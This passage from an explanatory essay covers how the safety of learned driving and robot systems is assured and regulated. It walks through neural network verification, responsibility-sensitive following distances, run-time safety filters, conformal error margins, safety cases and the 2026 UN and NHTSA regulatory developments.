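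*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided checking most of these by leaving each node undecided until the calculation required a choice. Katz and colleagues tested the method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 nodes of this type, while earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20. The networks use the speeds and courses of two aircraft to advise a turn or report that there is no conflict. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

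Newer tools calculate bounds on each node's output and divide the problem when the bounds are too loose. For example, a tool might have to prove that the output of a small network, $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, but this only shows that the sum is at most 2. If the tool treats positive and negative $x$ separately, one term is zero in each case, so the sum is at most 1.

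*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the stated property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows the range of networks.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
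| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is correct within stated ranges |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The controlled system stays safe throughout a bounded region |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Indoor robot vision (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Moving the camera by, for example, 0.01 mm doesn't change the label |
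| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one and all of the pixels don't change the label |

The largest networks are image classifiers, and the properties to be checked concern small changes to particular images. Only the control problems cover a machine that acts, observes the result and acts again, and their networks have a few thousand parameters, while robot policies often have hundreds of millions. Besides size, another obstacle is that nobody can write down which of all possible images contain a pedestrian, so a tool couldn't check that a network detects every pedestrian.

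Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this has limits. One such network classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and the winning tool could certify 66.0% as correct under slight pixel changes. Another network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool could certify 35.5% under those larger changes.

Verification tools can also have bugs. The organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They can generally detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so they hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

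### A safe following distance

Engineers can avoid analysing the network by proving a rule that its decisions have to obey. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. For a car that follows another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

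$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time,
- $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time,
- $b_{\min}$ is the least braking the rear car then applies,
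- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest the front car might brake, and
- the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². In that half second, it covers up to 10.4 metres and reaches up to 21.5 m/s. It then needs up to 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

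If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By induction, a car that always does this never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used software to check the proof for this direction of travel and turned the verified model into code for simulations.

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car could also guarantee braking at 8 m/s², the safe gap would be only 14 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, as it might by hitting a wall, the gap would have to be 68 metres. A gap of 43 metres is too short if the front car can brake at 10 m/s². Assuming the worst case would make normal traffic impossible, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values.

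The proof also assumes that the rear car knows where the front car is. Suppose the front car is stationary, which requires a gap of 68 metres, but the perception software detects it only at 40. The rear car travels another 10 metres before it responds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 30} \approx 13 \text{ metres per second}.$$

If the software never detects the car, the planner has no gap to calculate and continues at full speed. In both cases the planner applies the rule correctly to the information it has. If detectors miss children more often than adults, as some of the research detectors described earlier did, any guarantee that depends on detection also fails more often for children.

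Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately. They propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object, and claim that this would reduce the data needed to support a target of one death per billion hours from about a billion hours to about 100,000. This reduction depends on the systems failing independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs did not fail independently.

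### A trusted controller in reserve

A run-time monitor applies a proof while the machine is in use. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine and a simple, trusted one serves as a backup. At every step, the monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe after one more step under the complex one. If it couldn't, the trusted controller takes over immediately. The switch has to happen before the machine reaches the safety limit. A car, for example, has to start braking while it still has room to stop behind the car in front.

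The proof then covers the monitor and the trusted controller, and it holds whatever the learned policy does. Developers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof, so software updates are much less of a problem than they are for road-mileage evidence. Developers still need to check that the new policy completes its tasks.

Römer and colleagues built a filter of this kind for a robot arm that worked close to people. It checks whether the next part of the planned movement, followed by an emergency stop, would be safe wherever the person could move. If so, the arm continues. If not, the arm carries out the last emergency stop that passed the check, braking along its original path.

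Tests of the filter covered three tasks, including sorting blocks while a person reached for some of them and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each combination of task and policy was run 30 times with the filter and 30 times without it. Without the filter, the arm spent an average of 56% of the time in an unsafe state, in which it could have hit the person with more energy than the task allowed, whether or not it did. With the filter, there were no violations, and average task success was 80%, compared with 79% without it.

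Zero violations is less surprising than it looks, because the test scored the same condition that the filter enforces. On statistics alone, zero violations in 120 filtered rollouts is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 2.5%. The proof supports a much stronger claim, but only if the person moves no faster than assumed and the sensor errors stay within their limits.

### Control barrier functions

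A control barrier function adjusts commands gradually instead of switching controllers. Engineers define a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger, then allow only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h(x) + \alpha\,h(x) \ge 0.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the machine may approach the edge. If $h$ is the distance between a gripper and a stationary glass, and $\alpha$ is 10 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 cm away, but only 10 cm per second when it is 1 cm away. At each step, a small optimisation program finds the permitted command closest to the policy's command.

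In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) used this method to keep an arm away from a bottle or box that a person moved across its path. The unfiltered arm touched the object in 11 of 16 attempts, and the filtered arm in 3 of 16. If the filter had no effect, a gap this large would occur only about one time in a hundred, though the person could not move the object exactly the same way each time. The filtered arm completed its task 11 times and the unfiltered arm 13 times, so any drop in performance is too small to measure with so few attempts.

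The filter should have prevented every contact if the proof's assumptions had held, but they don't hold on a real arm. The proof assumes that the hazard is stationary, that its shape and position are known exactly, and that control is continuous. Agarwal's system estimated the hazard's shape from camera images, updated the hazard's position at intervals, and left the elbow and upper arm unprotected. If no command satisfied the condition, the system carried out the policy's original command, whereas a Simplex design would switch to a trusted controller.

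Perception errors seem to explain only part of the failures. In one set of simulations, the policy disturbed the hazard in 46.0% of episodes without the filter and 22.4% with it. When the filter received the hazard's exact shape and movement, the policy still disturbed the hazard in 18.4% of episodes.

Filters can also cause distribution shift. On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues compared their filter with one based on a barrier function, which pushed the arm off its path to avoid the person. The arm often ended up in positions unlike any in the policy's training data, and completed the task in 43% of rollouts instead of 80%. Braking along the path avoids this problem but can leave the arm stopped if an obstacle doesn't move.

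Some hazards are too complicated to describe with a distance, so researchers train the barrier function too. The filters in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) all kept a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents, but some did so partly by making the arm stall more often. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot with a learned filter completed ten obstacle courses without a collision. The barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which means the robot had left the set of states that the guarantee covers, and an extra safety margin around the obstacles prevented a collision.

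### Error margins from past data

Many of these proofs assume a limit on some error, such as a pedestrian's position being accurate to within half a metre. Conformal prediction sets such limits from data. A tester collects $n$ calibration examples that played no part in training, measures the error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate $\varepsilon$, the margin $q$ is the error at position

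$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error is then no larger than $q$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The reason is that if the new example comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The method works for any predictor, including a neural network too large to verify.

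With 99 examples and a permitted error rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. A permitted error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples, because $(n+1) \times 0.999$ must be no more than $n$, the number of examples. With exactly 999 examples, the margin is the largest error in the data. With 998, it would be the 999th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid margin is infinite.

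Even then, the 0.1% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have collected. If a particular set of 999 happens to contain no large errors, the margin will be too small. To be 95% confident that errors will exceed the margin from the set in use at most 0.1% of the time, the tester needs about 3,000 examples, as in the rule of three. The rate is also per prediction, so a car that makes ten predictions per second would have errors larger than its margin about 36 times an hour on average, often several times in a row because consecutive images are so similar.

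Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose 5% of the calibration examples come from the night, and the margin fails for 0.5% of daytime predictions and 10.5% of night ones. The overall rate is 1%, as intended. If the share of night driving rises to 40%, it becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.5\% + 0.4 \times 10.5\% = 4.5\%.$$

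As with test results, reweighting the examples can correct for a known change, but not for conditions missing from the data.

A wider margin reduces missed dangers but causes more unnecessary stops. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how learned filters block safe actions when calibrated to accept very few dangerous ones. The researchers therefore compared three designs at the same conformal bound and counted how often each blocked an action. A low rate of missed dangers means little without the rate of blocked actions, just as ManiGuard's low violation rates meant little for arms that hardly moved.

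### Whether anyone can specify correct driving

A proof needs a precise statement of what the system must never do. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that nobody can write one for driving as a whole. In their example, a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind, and harms no one. A specification that forbids running red lights would count this as a failure. Allowing an exception would require defining how much danger justifies it, and there would be endless further exceptions. The specification would also have to define who is to blame for a crash, since any car can crash because of someone else's mistake. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a crash instead.

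Defenders of proof can reply that they don't need to specify all of driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as a way to break safety into concrete conditions that engineers can check. The condition "Never hit the car in front, provided it brakes no harder than 8 m/s²" is precise and useful, and disputes about red lights don't affect it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, but deliberately leaves out general traffic law.

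The reply works for individual rules, but exceptions return when engineers combine them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if a car also had to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, as the truck does. A car between two others might then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. They left this duty out of the rule for following another car. Leaving it out also lets the software check each pair of cars separately. RSS includes a general duty to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another, but applying that duty to the truck requires predicting what everyone at the junction will do.

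O'Kelly and colleagues are probably right that nobody can prove a car's driving correct in general, but narrower proofs are still worth pursuing. A narrow rule such as "stay stopped while the school bus's stop arm is out" is easy to state, and a monitor that enforced it might have prevented the violations caused by Waymo's August 2025 software release. The monitor would not have prevented the January 2026 violation in Austin if it had relied on the remote assistant's wrong answer.

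## Safety cases, standards and official approval

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a decision to put a machine among the public. It breaks one large claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and argues that the evidence is strong enough. The evidence might include a proof about stopping distances, a crash record and a series of robot trials. Each of these supports a different claim, so someone still has to decide whether together they justify deploying the machine.

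### A safety case for a delivery robot

Suppose a 40-kilogram delivery robot has to cross a pavement between its depot and a loading bay. A learned detector looks for people, and a separate controller limits the robot's speed. The maker's main claim is that crossings in dry daylight injure someone at most once in a million times. The argument multiplies three numbers:

injuries per crossing = share of crossings with a person in the path × share of those in which the robot fails to stop × share of the resulting contacts that injure.

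| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone is in the path in at most 5% of crossings | Several weeks of video counts at the site | A new bus stop could bring more people |
| The robot fails to stop in at most 0.1% of those | 3,000 staged crossings with moving dummies and no failures, including hard cases found by a failure search in simulation | Dummies may not look or move enough like people |
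| At most 1% of contacts injure someone | A proof that the controller keeps the speed below 0.5 m/s, and 300 impacts on dummies, none above the injury limit | Someone may trip over the robot |
| The robot crosses only in dry daylight | Tests of the monitor that checks light and rain | The monitor may react late at dusk |
| The other claims stay true in use | Logs of every contact, and incident reports | People may not report minor injuries |

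The product is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one injury in two million crossings. The 0.1% and the 1% come from the rule of three, each with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Without the argument, the maker would need about three million injury-free real crossings to support the main claim.

That large saving depends on multiplying averages, which can hide an uneven risk. If a tenth of the dummies were child-sized, the tests included only 300 crossings and 30 impacts with them. For children, the upper limits are therefore 1% and 10%. If children are in the path in 0.5% of crossings, the evidence allows up to

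$$0.005 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 5 \text{ injuries per million crossings},$$

which is five times the rate that the maker claimed for everyone. The maker could run many more tests with child-sized dummies or lower the speed limit.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to think that a claim may be false. In a good safety case, the maker lists the defeaters and explains how it dealt with each one, or states that it remains open. The structure of the case also shows which evidence an update affects. Retraining the detector would invalidate the results of the 3,000 staged crossings, but not the proof about speed, because the speed controller is separate.

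### What UL 4600 and ISO 21448 require

UL 4600, a standard first published in the United States in 2020, requires the developer of a driverless vehicle to write a safety case and have someone independent assess it. The standard includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes. A developer may decide that an item doesn't apply but usually has to explain why. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable injury rate or require a particular test.

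It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that a claim is no longer true. For the delivery robot, contacts with people would be a good indicator. The claims in the table allow one contact in 20,000 crossings. If that rate were correct, the chance of the robot touching two people in its first 1,000 crossings would be only about one in 800. Two early contacts could therefore alert the maker to an error in the claimed rate long before it showed up in the injury figures.

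ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that vehicles cause when nothing has broken. For example, a detector that misses a child in a dinosaur costume may be working as its developers built it. ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose the acceptable level themselves and have to justify it. The main difficulty is that they can't count the hazardous situations that remain unknown.

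The newer ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (listed by BSI, 2025), specifically covers automated driving. It is a technical specification, which is a step below a full international standard.

### Releasing software before the crash data exist

A new software version has no crash record on the day of its release, so Waymo bases its release decision on a prediction. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a Waymo paper by Favaro and colleagues (2023), describes a safety case that the company keeps updating. Before release, reviewers consider simulations, collision-avoidance tests such as the comparison with a model of an attentive driver, and the predicted risk of collisions. After release, crash statistics show how the fleet performed.

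It makes sense to keep predictions made before a release separate from crash statistics collected after it, because crash statistics from earlier versions can't justify releasing the next one. They can show whether earlier predictions were accurate. Waymo's pre-release checks, for example, missed a fault in the August 2025 release that caused cars to pass stopped school buses. Waymo publishes its crash counts but not a prediction for each version, so outsiders can't judge how accurate its predictions usually are.

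### The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle rules has made the safety case central to international regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

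*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, gives the fullest public account of the draft. The draft would require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks from development through to use, and to have it audited regularly, both internally and independently. The manufacturer would also have to submit a safety case showing that the automated driving system is free from "unreasonable risk" in a stated operating domain.

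If the authorities doubt the evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, they can ask for demonstrations or further tests. A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools they use. Once the vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report those problems to the authorities. Each vehicle must also record data for investigators, including images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

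The driving requirements are general. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) gives the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver. That is a higher standard than the average driver in crash statistics. But the rules set no numerical limit on crashes, so each authority will have to judge what counts as unreasonable.

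Draft guidance on the rules also leaves much of the statistics to the manufacturer. In proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission removed statistical methods for choosing sample sizes from a passage on testing the fallback response. It instead encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios. Another passage, though, encourages them to explain the number of participants with calculations. By the rule of three, even if 30 people all take over the driving correctly when prompted, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

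According to a UN working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, neural networks in regulated safety systems don't continue to train while the vehicle is in use. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate again. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a broader UN reference document on AI in vehicles is due in June 2027.

### One framework, two legal instruments

The forum adopted the requirements in two forms because its members have different legal systems. The UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the draft, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without an approval system, such as the United States.

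| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How a country uses it | An authority approves a type of vehicle before sale | The country decides how to include it in national law |
| Recognition abroad | Approvals can count in other countries that apply the Regulation | None |
| Status | Draft until the objection period ends | Established by the vote of 24 June 2026, but not binding on manufacturers by itself |

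The UN Regulation enters into force on the day of its adoption, which can't come before the six-month objection period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the United Nations notice of 30 July overrides that date for the Regulation.

Even then, the rules won't automatically allow any driverless vehicle onto public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). National authorities will still issue the approvals. The EU already has its own procedure for fully automated vehicles, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

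Countries that use the Global Technical Regulation have more freedom. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each party to the 1998 agreement should begin a national process to adopt some or all of the regulation, and notify the forum in writing if it can't. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's representative told the drafting body her country was basing national rules on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

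The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but was not written for delivery robots on pavements. UN expert groups conclude in GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that such robots may need their own vehicle category.

### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA sets the federal safety standards and can investigate a certificate, but it doesn't normally approve a vehicle before sale. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial rides in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the car met every applicable standard.

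NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. Its opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is asking what process and data Tesla used for certification, and how far the certificate depends on treating some standards as inapplicable to the Cybercab. An audit query is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules, as Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* points out.

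The existing brake standard is an obvious problem for cars without manual controls. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) quotes its requirement that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA proposed changing the standard for these cars in June. According to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026), the agency says that existing standards stay in force until it finishes such revisions.

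Primary Ignition reports that NHTSA then ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath by 30 September. The agency asked, among other things, whether Tesla had certified the cars with temporary controls attached and then removed the controls. Tesla answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its response contains no information. Tesla may have given NHTSA a convincing explanation, but the public cannot check it.

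Tesla could have applied for an exemption, which allows a manufacturer to sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox applied for one, arguing that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. Protos reports that Zoox began commercial service under its exemption in July 2026.

Neither the standards at issue nor Tesla's certificate shows how well the Cybercab drives. A car with a steering wheel and a brake pedal could meet all the existing standards while running software that fails to detect children. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems in March 2026. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) notes that federal standards must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with test procedures manufacturers can use to check compliance.

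A requirement to be "free from unreasonable risk" would be hard to fit into that system, even though the United States voted for the UN rules. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. An advantage of objective tests is that two laboratories should reach the same verdict. But developers can train their systems for public tests, and the tests may omit situations that a good safety case would have to discuss.

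IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* quotes Philip Koopman, an engineering professor who led the writing of UL 4600. He warned that regulators could take years to resolve a "creative interpretation" of the standards while Tesla kept operating the cars. Approval before sale would avoid that problem but could delay a vehicle that turned out to be safer than human drivers.

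### Permits that widen in stages

A regulator can approve autonomous vehicles in stages, starting with a few vehicles under easy conditions and relaxing the limits as evidence accumulates. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes five stages, from tests with a safety driver to unrestricted driverless service. Its limits cover factors such as fleet size, area, hours, speed and weather.

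To advance, a company would have to meet standards for crashes, unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency services and similar events over a set number of miles. Poor results could send it back a stage. The proposed thresholds are placeholders, and SFCTA tested the scheme on invented data because companies don't have to report enough real data.

SFCTA distinguishes risk management, which limits how much danger the public faces, from statistical proof of safety. For example, suppose a stage allows 50 cars to drive 100 miles a day each for 90 days, or 450,000 miles. At a human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the cars would average about 0.1 such crashes over the stage. A fleet ten times as dangerous would average about one, but would still have a 39% chance of finishing the stage with none.

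The limit would still have protected people, because 2,500 equally dangerous cars would have caused about 47 serious crashes over the same period. Counting more common events can also reveal the danger sooner. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about two injury crashes in the 50-car stage, while a fleet ten times as dangerous would have about 17.

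California already issues separate permits for testing and deployment. When SFCTA wrote its proposal, the state had no minimum safety performance standard for either, and companies self-certified that their cars could operate safely in the stated domain. The state can later withdraw permission, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

NHTSA is also moving towards granting permission in stages, at least for exempted vehicles. Under its revised process, the agency attaches an initial operating permission to an exemption and can widen that permission as the automated driving system develops. This makes it easier for the agency to grant an exemption for what a vehicle can do now, without predicting everything its software might do later.

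### Standards for robots

Robot standards mostly require safeguards around a learned policy rather than tests of the policy itself. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part on industrial robots and another on the workplaces where companies install them. It requires manufacturers and installers to assess risks and provide reliable safety functions, such as emergency stops, speed limits and limits on contact force. The standard allows a neural network to choose an arm's movements as long as those functions keep the risk acceptable, but it includes no test of how often the network chooses badly.

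ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch objects or help people walk. The 2014 edition treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard that the maker must reduce, for instance with better sensing or a narrower range of tasks. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a method for testing a learned policy. A revision extends the scope to service robots more generally.

Both standards often rely on stopping the machine, but cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs makes it fall. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the ground could release about 530 joules in a fall, roughly 100 times the energy of the delivery robot moving at 0.5 m/s. ISO 25785-1, which is still being written, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that must balance actively.

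The standard will have to deal with a harder version of the problem of learned behaviour. If a learned policy keeps the robot upright, the policy is part of the safety function, and a simple controller can't make the robot safe by switching off the motors, because it would fall. The robot may need a proven way to crouch or lower itself to the ground. Until the standard is finished, manufacturers have to use general machinery rules and their own risk assessments to argue that their robots are safe.

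The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, is more specific about machine learning. If a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an outside body must assess it before sale. An autonomous machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and its maker must be able to correct it to keep it safe. For software-based safety systems, the machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

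A learned detector that triggers the delivery robot's emergency stop might need outside assessment, while a learned policy that only arranges parcels would not. The rule's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers networks whose weights stay fixed after training. The rule also gives makers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions where they can, which usually makes the safety case simpler.

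### Learned components in aircraft

Engineers who certify conventional aircraft software trace each piece of code to a written requirement and show that their tests exercise it. This works poorly for a neural network, because individual weights don't correspond to requirements. The European aviation regulator EASA has therefore developed an approach called learning assurance. Developers have to show that the training and test data cover the operating domain, that they controlled the training process, and that the network performs well on data that wasn't used to train it.

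Certification work has concentrated on neural networks whose weights stay fixed in flight, and on uses where a pilot or a conventional system can limit the effect of an error. Even with these restrictions, no practical amount of test data can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, a problem Butler and Finelli described in 1993. Designers of the most critical functions therefore still need a separate safeguard that they can verify.

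### Who should argue the case

The most serious objection to safety cases is that the maker writes them. A company that wants to launch its product can choose favourable tests and describe awkward results as minor. Even honest engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

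The safety case process can fail badly. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after its safety case was completed, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the identified hazards unresolved.

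Defenders reply that independent assessment can catch such errors. UL 4600 requires it, and the UN rules let authorities audit manufacturers and run their own confirmatory tests. Those tests can be simulated, and the assessor can choose scenarios inside or outside the operating domain. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, who failed to stop it. An assessor needs enough time, access and expertise to disagree with the manufacturer. The draft UN guidance also says that test laboratories don't need accreditation under the usual international standard.

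Stating doubts openly helps if someone has to act on them. The delivery robot's maker, for example, could commit to lowering the robot's maximum speed unless tests with child-sized dummies met a limit set in advance. Without such commitments, doubts can be listed and then ignored.

Companies can less easily select only favorable data from real-world use if they must report all relevant events and the distance driven. NHTSA says its contact with companies under the crash-reporting order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. These data can correct a mistaken safety case, but only after the public has faced the risk. They are also much less useful if outsiders can't see them, as with Tesla's answers about the Cybercab.

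The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, has cautioned that the UN rules are only a beginning, and the drafters plan further work. They list remote assistance among the subjects that the first version doesn't address, although a wrong answer from a remote assistant led a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission proposed in October 2026 adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and that the next drafting session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, will also discuss safety cases and monitoring.

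### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There seems to be no controlled study of whether requiring safety cases reduces accidents. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for a 2017 NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They identified seven claimed benefits and set out evidence for and against each, but did not run a trial comparing accident rates.

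Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people, but it also changed the regulator and many working practices. As with Waymo's recalls, a before-and-after comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the safety cases. A single failure such as the Nimrod shows that a safety case can be worthless, but it isn't evidence that safety cases make accidents more common.

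The UN rules may offer a better opportunity for research because countries will adopt them at different times. Researchers could compare changes in serious crashes per mile between countries that require safety cases and those that do not yet. They would need mileage and crash reports from both groups, starting before the rules took effect. Even then, a country might adopt the rules because its companies could already meet them, so the comparison would be much weaker than a randomised trial.
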